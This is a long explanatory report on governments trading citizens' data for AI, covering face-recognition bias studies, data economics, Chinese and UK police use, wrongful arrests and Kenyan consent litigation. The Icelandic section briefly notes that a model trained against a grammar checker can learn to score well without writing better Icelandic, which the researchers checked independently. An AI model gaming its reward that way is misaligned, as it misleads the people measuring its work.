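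Many of the people whose photographs train these generators never agreed to it, and some groups are scarce among them. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the imbalance by building a generator that takes age, race and sex as settings. They trained it on about 50,000 real faces and used it to generate equal numbers of every type. The resulting 150,000 images of roughly 15,000 invented people score 0.05 on a measure where 0 is perfectly even, compared with 0.45 to 0.58 for the collections of real photographs.

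But the generator made faces that were too similar when the combination of age and race was rare in its real training data, and Karpukhin and colleagues had to filter them out. When they asked Flux, a general image generator, for an even mix of people, the labels became much more even but the faces became more alike. A balanced synthetic set can therefore contain the right number of people from a group but teach the network little about telling them apart, which a system with a high false match rate needs to learn.

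### Icelandic

Outside face recognition, the government of Iceland began working with OpenAI in 2023 to make the company's models better at Icelandic. This was a mild form of trading data for AI, because Icelanders gave language expertise and hoped for a better chatbot in return.

*SAGA* (2026), a separate project, measured a small Nordic language model's Icelandic before and after further training on 20,000 Icelandic sentences. The project wasn't an exchange with a government. The training used a grammar checker to reward correct output. Because a model can learn to score well with the checker without writing better Icelandic, the researchers also used an independent grammar program and native speakers to evaluate it. The independent program's score rose from 75.8% before training by an average of 3.3 percentage points over three runs. Native speakers preferred the new model's text in 80%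 of comparisons. A second round of training lowered the scores.

So 20,000 sentences were enough for an improvement that native speakers noticed. But the project trained the model to write grammatically, which is a narrower goal than making it useful to Icelanders. The result also can't be credited to OpenAI's work with the government.

### What changes with a national database

The face experiments described here used celebrity photographs from the web or synthetic faces. None trained on a national database that a government had traded, so applying their results to a country like Zimbabwe means extrapolating.

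How much a database would add depends on how the group is defined. According to *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022), a widely used public collection has about 5 million images of 91,000 people, of whom 14.5%, or roughly 13,000, are African. A developer with this collection has already passed the steepest part of the curve that Gwilliam and colleagues measured. But these people are celebrities, and in Wang's test set, software assigned the label "African". Many may well be American or European. NIST's figures show that error rates differ several-fold between African countries. If Zimbabweans are a distinct group for the network, n_g for them may be close to zero, and the first few thousand Zimbabwean faces could help a great deal.

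Training on a whole population would also make the results hard to check. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) measured how much better a model looks when people in the test also appeared in its training data. The overlap distorted the false non-match rate (FNMR) by a factor of 3.6 when the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and by a factor of 13.9 at one in a million. If a supplier trained on every registered voter and then reported its accuracy on voters, the figure would probably be much too high.

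Some of that advantage might be real for the operator, since the network would have been trained on photographs of the people the operator searches for. The advantage wouldn't apply to people who turn 18 the following year, or to anyone else missing from the roll. To find out what the data is worth, the government would have to keep some people's photographs out of training and use them for testing.

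The government could also release the data in stages. The supplier would first train on data from, say, 10,000 people, and the government would measure the model's errors on people whose data it had kept back before deciding whether to release 100,000. Forecasts from Rolf's ten pilots varied widely, so measuring at each stage would be safer than predicting the value of the full database from the first one.

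## Economic studies of who gains from government data

Economists call data non-rival because one company's use of it leaves just as much for the next. Any number of companies can train on the same million photographs, and a government that gives a supplier its database still has the database. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) worked out what this means for who should control data.

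A trained model is non-rival too. A supplier that improves its face recognition with one country's photographs can sell the better version in fifty other countries. The supplier's gain depends on how many customers it has, while the country gains only from its own use of the software and whatever else it negotiated.

### Why companies hoard data

Hospitals could train much better skin-cancer software on every patient's images than on only their own patients' images. But each hospital has little to gain from selling its images widely, and may fear strengthening its competitors. In a 2019 working paper, Jones and Tonetti modeled this problem with invented but plausible numbers and compared four ways of controlling data.

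| Who controls the data | Share of a firm's data that other firms use | Welfare, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who maximises welfare | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers, who can sell to many firms | 49% | 99% |
| Firms | 13% | 93% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 40% |

Welfare here combines consumption and privacy. The calculation assumes that sharing all of a person's data with every firm is as bad as losing 10% of that person's consumption. Jones and Tonetti present the numbers as an illustration. The 40% figure for a ban on sales deserves the least weight, because their model treats every firm's data as equally useful to every other firm, which makes a ban look especially harmful.

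*Is data nonrivalrous*, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's reply to Jones and Tonetti, argues that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The definition matters for exclusive deals because, although photographs are non-rival, the advantage of having photographs that competitors lack disappears once competitors get them. A government can sell that advantage to one supplier, probably for a higher price, or let several suppliers train on the photographs and hope that competition improves the software. Jones and Tonetti's argument favours letting several suppliers train.

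### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) starts from a different property of data, which is that records about one person also reveal something about similar people. It illustrates the consequences with two people and one company, which I'll call Ruth, Sam and the buyer.

The buyer wants to estimate something about each of them, such as a health risk, and complete knowledge of either person is worth 1 to it. Ruth values complete privacy at 0.5 and Sam values it at 2. Their risks have a correlation of 0.9, so Ruth's data removes 0.9², or 81%, of the buyer's uncertainty about Sam, and Sam's data does the same for Ruth. (Acemoglu and colleagues leave Sam's value and the correlation open; these numbers are for illustration.)

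If the two were unrelated, Ruth would sell and Sam would refuse, because the buyer would never pay 2 for something worth 1. But once Ruth sells, Sam can protect only the remaining 19% by refusing. Once Sam sells too, the same is true of Ruth. The lowest price each will accept is:

price = value of privacy × (1 − correlation²)

| | Ruth | Sam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price accepted | 0.095 | 0.38 | 0.475 |
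| Loss of privacy | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Worth to the buyer | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The buyer pays 0.475 for information worth 2, and Ruth and Sam lose privacy worth 2.5, so the sale leaves the three of them worse off by 0.5 in total. As the correlation approaches 1, the price approaches zero, however much Sam cares about privacy. A low price is therefore poor evidence that people don't mind sharing their data. If Sam valued privacy at less than 1, the sale would be worthwhile overall, but the buyer would still keep most of the gain.

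Competition between buyers doesn't solve the problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that it can make it worse. They propose a mediator who transforms each person's data to remove what it reveals about others. That could work for advertising, but it would probably defeat the purpose of training face recognition on an under-represented group, because the developer wants one person's photographs to help the model recognize similar people.

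A version of Sam's problem arises with face databases, because once a developer has trained on enough people from a group, the model works better on the whole group, including those who refused. If the government allows refusals, refusing still keeps a person's photograph out of the gallery. A government that sells everyone's records together could in principle charge for the harm to people like Sam, since no neighbour can sell separately for less. But the officials who negotiate the price don't bear most of that harm.

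### Police contracts in China

The best evidence on whether government data helps companies comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and matched them with government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted the software that each company registered with the industry ministry, as Chinese firms must do for new products and major upgrades. A text classifier sorted the products into commercial, government and general categories. It identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, so the counts for each category are noisy.

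Beraja and colleagues couldn't see what data each company received, so they used surveillance cameras as a proxy. They called a police contract data-rich if the local prefecture, a city-sized administrative area, had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median when it awarded the contract. A dense network films the same person repeatedly, which provides the varied images of each person that a voter roll lacks. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

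Their method, triple differences, combines three comparisons. They compared each company's output before and after its first police contract. They compared companies that already had a contract with those that did not yet have one, which removes growth common to the whole industry. They also compared companies whose first contract was data-rich with those whose first contract was data-scarce, which removes the effects common to all police contracts. The table shows the estimated increase in products three years after the contract.

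| Type of software | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The differences equal 20% of the pre-contract level for commercial software and 52% for government software. The commercial estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products, so the effect could be fairly small. Most of the increase also occurred after data-scarce contracts, and richer data accounts for about a quarter of the commercial increase after a data-rich contract. Data-scarce contracts came with some data too, so the full contribution of data may be larger.

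### Separating data from money and connections

A police contract brings a company money, a reputation and contacts in government. The comparison removes the effect of these benefits only to the extent that both kinds of contract provide them equally. They might not, since heavily surveilled places may be richer or award bigger contracts. Beraja and colleagues therefore controlled for contract value, local income per person and the tasks described in the contract, and the estimates hardly changed.

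To test whether reputation explained the effect, the researchers looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, so that the new contract told customers less about the group's quality. To test whether connections explained it, they excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and separately excluded contracts from each company's home province. The effect remained in every test. Companies that won data-rich contracts were older and had released more software beforehand, about 27 products compared with 21, but the gap in output between the two groups had not been growing before the contracts.

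Companies may also have learned to manage large datasets, which would help them with any product. They released more data-management software after data-rich contracts, but controlling for how much of this software a company had made beforehand barely changed the main result. The researchers therefore attribute much of the effect to the data itself, or to algorithms trained on it.

It is harder to rule out the alternative explanation that police in places with many cameras are more experienced and demanding customers, and that companies learn from them in ways the contract text doesn't reveal. The researchers also treat reusing the data and reusing an algorithm trained on it as the same thing. The two are nearly the same for the company, but a rule requiring it to delete the footage would prevent only reuse of the data.

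More products don't necessarily mean fewer errors. A company could release two more programs for tracking shoppers without reducing its false match rate for anyone. The researchers did not measure accuracy by group, and the companies they studied were all Chinese, as were the governments that hired them.

### Unrest and the demand for surveillance

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), by the same research group, examines why police buy this software. It combines the procurement records with news-based data on protests, public demands and threats in Chinese prefectures. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its typical variation), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. Places that had bought face recognition later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hires were for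 desk jobs.

The researchers used weather to test whether unrest caused the purchases, because weather affects whether a protest happens on a given day but is otherwise unlikely to affect police software budgets. They predicted unrest from the weather combined with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China. This predicted unrest had an even larger effect on purchases, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

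The software also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that favours protests increased unrest by about a quarter less in prefectures that had one standard deviation more police face recognition. Where police had also bought more cameras, the reduction was at least half. Face recognition bought by other agencies had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments simply had both more AI and less unrest. But police did not buy the software at random, and censorship may have kept some protests out of news reports.

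Companies that won police contracts after unrest released about ten more products over two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The ten products include the effects of the money and everything else a contract brings, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.9 from data-rich contracts. The tripling starts from a low base, as the researchers found only 176 export deals among the 7,837 companies. Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability, and that repression is not the main source of its AI innovation.

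### Who imports surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, followed the technology abroad. They collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China exported the most, with 250 deals, and the United States came second with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, the average importer's deals looked like this:

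| Importing countries | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 48 strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Rich countries buy more technology of every kind, so the researchers also compared surveillance AI with other advanced exports such as robotics. On that measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. American exports showed no such difference, and Chinese aid did not explain China's pattern.

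Weak democracies and autocracies were also about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, though this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Imports did not rise before the unrest, and the researchers found no similar pattern for strong democracies or for American exports.

Countries that imported more during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the imports caused this, since a government tightening its control might buy cameras and restrict the opposition at the same time. Imports from the United States were associated with a similar decline, estimated less precisely. Only 1 of 21 countries with high imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with low imports. This is weak evidence, because if the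 six transitions were distributed at random, the high-import group would have one or none about 11% of the time.

### What this implies for exchanges between countries

None of these studies observed a government giving population data to a foreign supplier. The export database records who sold to whom, but not whether the buyer paid partly in data. Applying the results to a case like Zimbabwe's is therefore an inference.

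The supplier would probably also gain from a foreign government's data. If the agreement lets the company keep what it learned, it can use this in products for other customers. The gain could be smaller than in China, because Chinese police were paying customers who supplied footage continuously, while a foreign government might send one file of ID portraits.

The benefit to the wider economy probably doesn't carry over to a country that sends its data abroad. In China, the companies that made the extra products were in the same country as the people on camera, so China could tax the profits and employ the engineers. If Zimbabwe sent footage from Harare to Guangzhou, China would get those gains and Zimbabwe's government would get a surveillance system. More accurate software wouldn't necessarily help Zimbabweans, since people planning a protest might prefer that it be less accurate.

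Beraja and colleagues also found that data-rich Chinese contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids, which they read as a sign that companies value these contracts. If the data is part of the attraction, police departments with more cameras were receiving part of its value as a discount. A government that negotiates with one supplier gives up the competition that produces such discounts.

### Proposals for a better price

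Alberto Lemma, who studies digital technology and AI at the London think tank ODI Global, told African Business that African governments should bargain collectively over data, perhaps through the continent's free trade area. He compared the idea to a "mini-OPEC", after the cartel of oil exporters. In return for data, governments would ask for AI tools, medicines, cheaper use of models, research partnerships and help building local expertise.

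An example with invented numbers shows why negotiating as a bloc could help countries. Suppose five neighbouring countries have similar populations, so the first country's data is worth 100 to a supplier and each additional country's data adds only 10. If the countries compete, the supplier can tell each one that it already has the others' data, so each gets at most 10. If they negotiate together, they can ask for up to 140, or 28 each.

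But the bloc is fragile. While the other four hold out, one country could sell separately and ask for up to 100 instead of 28, after which the others' data would be worth 10 each. Lemma warns that outsiders can easily split African countries and isolate the weak ones, and 21 African countries had signed separate health agreements with the United States by July 2026. A data cartel is also weaker than an oil cartel because oil buyers have to keep buying, while a supplier that has finished training a model can keep selling it even if every member stops sharing data.

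A bloc would hold together better if its members' data were not interchangeable. NIST found large differences in face recognition error rates between African countries, so Kenyan face data may be a poor substitute for Somali data. Members could also agree that if one of them gets better terms, the others get them too, which would make it more expensive for a supplier to buy off one country.

Lemma argues that African countries lose nothing by refusing to share data, because they end up where they started. That is roughly true when a company only offers software. But a country can lose existing aid if the other side makes it conditional on sharing data, as happened when the United States ended its health assistance to Zimbabwe.

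The price also has a ceiling. Using image-recognition results from Google and Facebook, Jones and Tonetti estimated that doubling the number of training images cuts the error rate by about 6%. By that estimate, adding 10 million photographs to a collection of 300 million would cut the error rate by about 0.3%. So a country's data is worth little if it resembles what the buyer already has. African Business cites an estimate from GIZ, Germany's development agency, that only 2% of AI training data comes from Africa, which suggests that African data could be worth more than its volume implies.

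Even then, a supplier could pay volunteers instead. Paying 10,000 people $20 each would cost $200,000 plus expenses, and a government asking for much more would lose the sale. Long medical histories are much harder to replace this way, so governments probably have more bargaining power over health records than over face data.

Preferential access to the finished model is probably the easiest concession for a country to win, because another copy costs the supplier little. It should cover later versions too, since those are trained on the country's data. However, a discount on police software mostly benefits the police, while free diagnostic software could benefit the patients whose records trained it.

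Shares in products are harder to enforce. A country would have to show that a particular product depended on its data, and the supplier holds the records that could prove it. Beraja and colleagues needed data on hundreds of companies to detect a difference of two products, and they could not trace any product to a particular city's cameras. A fixed percentage of the supplier's sales within the bloc would avoid that dispute, though the supplier could raise its prices there to recover the cost.

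## Records of police and state use of face recognition

The argument for handing over a population's data depends on three claims: face recognition makes more mistakes about the group than about other people, training on the group's data would reduce those mistakes, and fewer mistakes would benefit the group. NIST found high error rates for many African countries, and the training experiments suggest that a group's own data usually helps, at least up to a point. Neither NIST's figures nor the experiments can show that fewer mistakes benefit the group, because that depends on how operators use the software.

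### Britain's Police National Database

Police across the UK can compare a picture of an unknown person, say from a shop's camera or a witness's phone, with about 19 million photographs of people whom officers have detained. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the shared Police National Database, according to the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software. A trained operator looks through the faces that the software returns, and an investigating officer is supposed to check any match against other evidence.

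The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of software from the German company Cognitec. Testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. With no minimum match score, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches for people in the gallery. It did much worse for some groups than for others in another 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the gallery.

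| Group | Searches returning a false match, threshold 0.8 | People in the gallery correctly found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate for white people reflects at most one false match, since two in 3,914 searches would be 0.05%. "A hundred times as many" is therefore a rough ratio, although chance can't explain a gap this wide. At 0.9 there were no false matches for any group, but the software began to miss people, Black people most often.

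The laboratory points out that a false match in this kind of search affects a lookalike in the gallery, who is there because police once detained them, rather than the unknown person in the picture.

The real gallery is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. If 1% of its photographs show Black women, that is 190,000, about six times the 30,000 in the test. If false matches occur only among Black women and each search consists of independent comparisons, the FPIR for Black women at 0.8 would rise from 9.9% to about 48%. The 1% is invented, but the laboratory's percentages probably understate the rate of false matches in practice.

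### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to use a higher match threshold, which removed much of the bias. Wilding and Boffey reported from the council's documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that the share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its order the following month.

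At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number with a possible match from about 14,000 to 3,500. Whether that was a bad trade depends on how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, and Wilding and Boffey report no figure. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of correct matches. If the council chose a similar threshold and real searches behaved like the test, at most about 1,100 of the 10,500 lost leads would have been correct, and the rest would have been wrong. But a blurred CCTV still of the right person can easily score below a high threshold, so the forces may have lost many good leads too. Checking a few hundred of the lost matches would have given a fair estimate of how many were correct.

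The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the chance of finding someone who is in the gallery is over 99% at the operational setting. The laboratory measured 92% at a threshold of 0.9, so police are almost certainly using a lower one.

The Home Office replied that the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", and that people check every result. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that police would act on a match only after trained officers had carefully reviewed it. The police reissued their training and guidance, while the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned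 because of a false match.

Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, learned of it more than a year later, about a week before the Home Office published the results. Emily Keaney, its deputy commissioner, called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

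### What changed in 2026

The inspectorate reported in November 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarized the findings in *Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (2026). By its account, 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the council's order. Police therefore don't seem to have returned to anything like the stricter setting, unless the two figures cover different systems.

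The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that in some cases officers placed "excessive reliance" on possible matches without enough checks. Police didn't always record their searches, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The missing records weaken the reassurance about wrongful arrests, because a force that doesn't write down why someone became a suspect can't count its mistakes. Keeping old photographs also exposed people who shouldn't have been in the gallery to false matches.

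About 98% of Police Scotland's retrospective searches produced no potential match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If Police Scotland counts only matches that an operator has confirmed, that would explain most of the difference from 74% and mean that its operators discard nearly everything the software returns. But the threshold or the pictures may also differ.

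The replacement algorithm comes from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it put the right person first in all 3,513 searches. It made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale, but gaps between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of people overall, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. At a threshold loose enough that 5% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match, the laboratory found significant differences only by age.

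This algorithm is much better, but the "no errors" result comes from 3,914 searches for people absent from the gallery, using good photographs. The true FPIR could be as high as 0.08% and still produce no errors in that test. In a gallery a hundred times larger, that rate would rise to about 8%. The operator also still chooses the threshold, and could pick one that produces a high rate of false matches, spread fairly evenly.

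The Home Office had planned to start operational tests early in 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, it says that forces can start rolling out the new algorithm in 2027. It also promises a legal requirement for independent bias tests and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. These would address the delay in 2024, when the police chiefs who knew about the bias also decided what to do about it.

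Britain found its better algorithm by testing a finished product on a few hundred people who had consented. It could have reduced false matches sooner by keeping the higher threshold. Both remedies require far less sacrifice than trading a population's photographs for training, so anyone proposing such a trade should explain why they wouldn't be enough.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

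American police have arrested at least ten people because of a false face match. The Washington Post counted eight in January 2025, and reporters have documented at least two more cases since.

In the best-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's camera to an old driver's licence photograph of him. A security contractor then picked Williams out of a set of photographs, which seemed to confirm the match, but the contractor had only watched the same video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid $300,000 to settle the case and agreed to stop making arrests based on a face match alone.

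In New York in 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams after a victim chose his photograph from a lineup that followed a face search. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. That year Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, before bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time.

Most of the people on the Post's list are Black. That fits the error rates that NIST and the British laboratory measured, but it could also result from the disproportionate number of Black people in American galleries of arrest photographs.

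The count of ten is surely too low, because cases come to light mainly when the person sues or talks to a journalist. Nobody can calculate a rate either, since most American police forces don't publish how many searches they run. Even so, these cases are the strongest evidence that fewer false matches would benefit the people wrongly matched. Simpler checks could also have prevented these mistakes. In Trevis Williams's case, measuring his height would probably have been enough.

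### How well people catch false matches

British and American police both rely on a person to reject the software's mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison each judged twelve pairs of photographs. Nine pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as very similar, and three showed the same person twice. The researchers grouped the different-person pairs by how strict a threshold they would pass.

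Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs in the loosest band, where the false match rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and 21% in the strictest band, where it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A strict threshold removes the easy mistakes, and the wrongly matched faces that remain look alike to people as well.

A higher threshold still prevents far more false matches than it makes harder for reviewers to spot. Out of a million comparisons between strangers, about 900 fall in the loosest band and 9 in the strictest. If the reviewers' error rates held for all of these pairs, reviewers would wrongly accept about 77 false matches from the loosest band and about 2 from the strictest. The real numbers would be lower, because the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band. This counts against the British decision to lower the threshold and rely on human checks.

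The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches, so human review loses good leads. How often they were fooled varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, though the algorithms were about equally accurate. A police force choosing software could therefore test the software and its own staff together.

Police operators have some training, which probably helps, but their task is harder than the volunteers' was. The volunteers saw clear, front-facing photographs and did not know the algorithm's result. An operator sees a poor picture next to a list of faces that a computer has already picked out. The laboratory's tests assumed a list of up to 200 candidates. A gallery of 19 million also contains much closer look-alikes than the 2,087 people in the experiment.

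### When the match is correct

Correct matches can help victims of crime. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police ran the CCTV pictures through face recognition and arrested him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life in 2021. The force found that face recognition typically identifies a person in minutes, compared with about fourteen days without it. This is a single case chosen by a department that promotes the technology, so it doesn't show how often such arrests happen.

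London's Metropolitan Police uses live cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that there were 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the force's annual report, but ten cases are too few to establish a rate.

More than half of the correct alerts didn't end in an arrest, partly because watchlists include people whom police want to check on. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, officers used the cameras to help them stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Many people would approve of stopping the other 79, but the algorithm doesn't decide who is on the watchlist, and it would work just as well with a list of people who had organised a march.

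Uganda's police have used a camera network to track down suspects after protests, though the record is incomplete. They bought the network, which has face recognition, from the Chinese company Huawei at a reported cost of $126 million. In November 2020 protests broke out after police arrested Robert Kyagulanyi, the opposition presidential candidate and singer known as Bobi Wine, and at least 54 people died. Quartz reported that month that police had arrested more than 800 people and had confirmed using the camera system to track down suspects.

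The police's admission is good evidence that they used the system against people involved in the protests. It doesn't establish how many arrests came from a face match, because the network can also read number plates and officers can watch the footage themselves. Some of those arrested may have committed crimes during the unrest. The Wall Street Journal reported a more famous allegation in 2019, that Huawei technicians helped Ugandan officers break into Kyagulanyi's messages. Huawei denied it, and the allegation concerned spyware, not face recognition.

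The record for Russia is stronger because it includes court files, which tie the cameras to particular people, as a police spokesman's general statement does not. In an investigation published in March 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that face-recognition cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police stopped some of them in the Moscow metro before they could reach a demonstration. The files may still mislead in individual cases, since an officer might credit a camera to hide an informant.

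Russia is also relevant to the argument for inclusion, because face recognition software is accurate for Russians. NIST found the lowest false match rates among people born in Eastern Europe. This accuracy presumably spared many Moscow commuters a wrongful stop, but it also helped police find the protesters.

### The case against inclusion

In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), Nabil Hassein, a Black software developer and teacher, urged Black people to oppose face recognition rather than help to improve it. Researchers such as Joy Buolamwini had drawn attention to software that couldn't detect dark-skinned faces, and many people concluded that developers should use more diverse training data. Hassein argued that the institutions able to use face recognition on a large scale, above all the police, would mostly use it to control Black people, and that software that fails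 on Black faces gives those institutions less power to do so.

One objection to Hassein's argument is that police use the software anyway, and misidentified people are harmed now. The software's weakness on faces like Robert Williams's did not protect him. An algorithm that often fails to detect a person's face may hide that person, but one that detects the face and confuses it with others puts more innocent people under suspicion. Hassein's argument is much stronger for failed detections and missed matches than for false matches, where the measured gaps are largest.

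The reply depends on police continuing to use a bad system for as long as it stays bad. They did so with the Police National Database, which forces kept searching for two years after their chiefs learned of the bias. But Essex police paused their live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Detroit tightened its rules only after wrongful arrests became public. Errors sometimes give opponents leverage, and a supplier that fixes the errors removes that leverage along with the harm.

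Better software may also lead police to search more. After Cognitec's 2021 upgrade, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches. British forces ran more than half a million searches on the database between 2018 and 2024, and POST puts retrospective searches in 2024 alone at 252,798. The upgrade can't be the only reason for this volume, because the government was deliberately increasing searches by then. If every search carries some risk to people in the gallery, a lower error rate per search doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total as searches increase.

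Hassein's position has a downside for Black victims of crime, who also benefit when police find the right attacker. How to weigh this against the harm of surveillance depends on which searches police make.

### Who gains from each kind of match

When police use face recognition to search for someone, the software may return the right person or an innocent look-alike. The search may be one that most people in the community would want, such as for a violent attacker, or one they wouldn't, such as for a peaceful protester. People will disagree about some searches, but these two examples are fairly clear.

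| | A search the community wants | A search the community does not want |
|---|---|---|
| Correct match | The victim, the public and the police gain; the attacker loses | The government gains; the protester loses, and others may stay at home |
| False match | The real attacker gains; the look-alike and the victim lose | The protester gains time; the look-alike loses |

Better accuracy turns false matches into correct ones. Let h be the harm that each correction spares a look-alike, v the value to the community of finding an attacker, and p the harm of finding a protester. If a share q of the searches are unwanted, the average gain to the community from each corrected match is

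h + (1 − q)v − qp

This is positive only while q is below (h + v) ÷ (v + p). With invented values of 1 for h and v and 3 for p, accuracy benefits the community as long as fewer than half of the searches are unwanted. If p is 9 because finding a protester leads to torture, the limit falls to one in five. A government can raise q at any time, including after its people's photographs have improved the software.

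## Court rulings, dataset audits and surveys on consent

People seldom have a say when their government trades their records. Courts have begun to rule on what permission such a trade needs. People often use "consent" for three different kinds of permission.

### Three kinds of permission

A person gives informed consent when they understand a particular use of their data and freely agree to it. Legal authority is the power a constitution or statute gives an official body to collect or share records, often without asking each person. In a collective decision, a community uses its own institutions to decide about data that describes its members as a group.

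A person's consent alone does not give a company legal authority to collect their data. Hundreds of thousands of Kenyans let the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin scan their eyes, but its operators had not registered with the data-protection regulator, which Kenyan law requires even when people consent.

A state can also have legal authority to use people's data without their consent. People who apply for an American visa must supply a photograph, which the State Department can share with NIST for testing face recognition. Applicants agree to the photograph in order to travel, without being asked about the tests.

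Consent from individuals is also not always consent from their group. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people of the Grand Canyon, signed broadly worded forms and gave blood to Arizona State University researchers studying diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. The migration conflicts with the Havasupai's own account of their origins. Findings on these subjects affect every member, including those who gave no blood. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

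### Kenya's courts and the American health agreement

The litigation over Kenya's health agreement with the United States, signed on 4 December 2025, is the best test of whether a government can consent on behalf of its people. Health Policy Watch reports that an earlier draft gave the US unrestricted access to Kenya's health data, and that after local organisations protested, the signed version made data sharing subject to Kenyan law.

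The Consumers Federation of Kenya sued first. Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the agreement only where it involved sharing health data, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). The aid could in principle have continued without the data, but the two were hard to separate. Later American payments depend on progress against agreed targets, as Munga and Mosero (2026) point out in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, and the United States needs the data to check that progress.

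Okiya Omtatah, a senator, challenged the whole data-sharing agreement in a second petition. He told reporters that health data "belong to each individual", according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Omtatah Breaks Silence After Court Ruled on His Petition* (2025). The agreement instead makes Kenya the owner. On Omtatah's view, the government would need each patient's consent to share their records, whereas state ownership would let officials decide for everyone, within the limits of the law.

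In the High Court of Kenya case *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (2025), the government argued that the agreement was non-binding and so did not need parliament's approval, and that the case was premature because implementation had not begun. It also argued that the sudden withdrawal of American funding had endangered treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Omtatah replied that the agreement imposed detailed obligations whatever it was called, and that the government could not bind the people without their consent.

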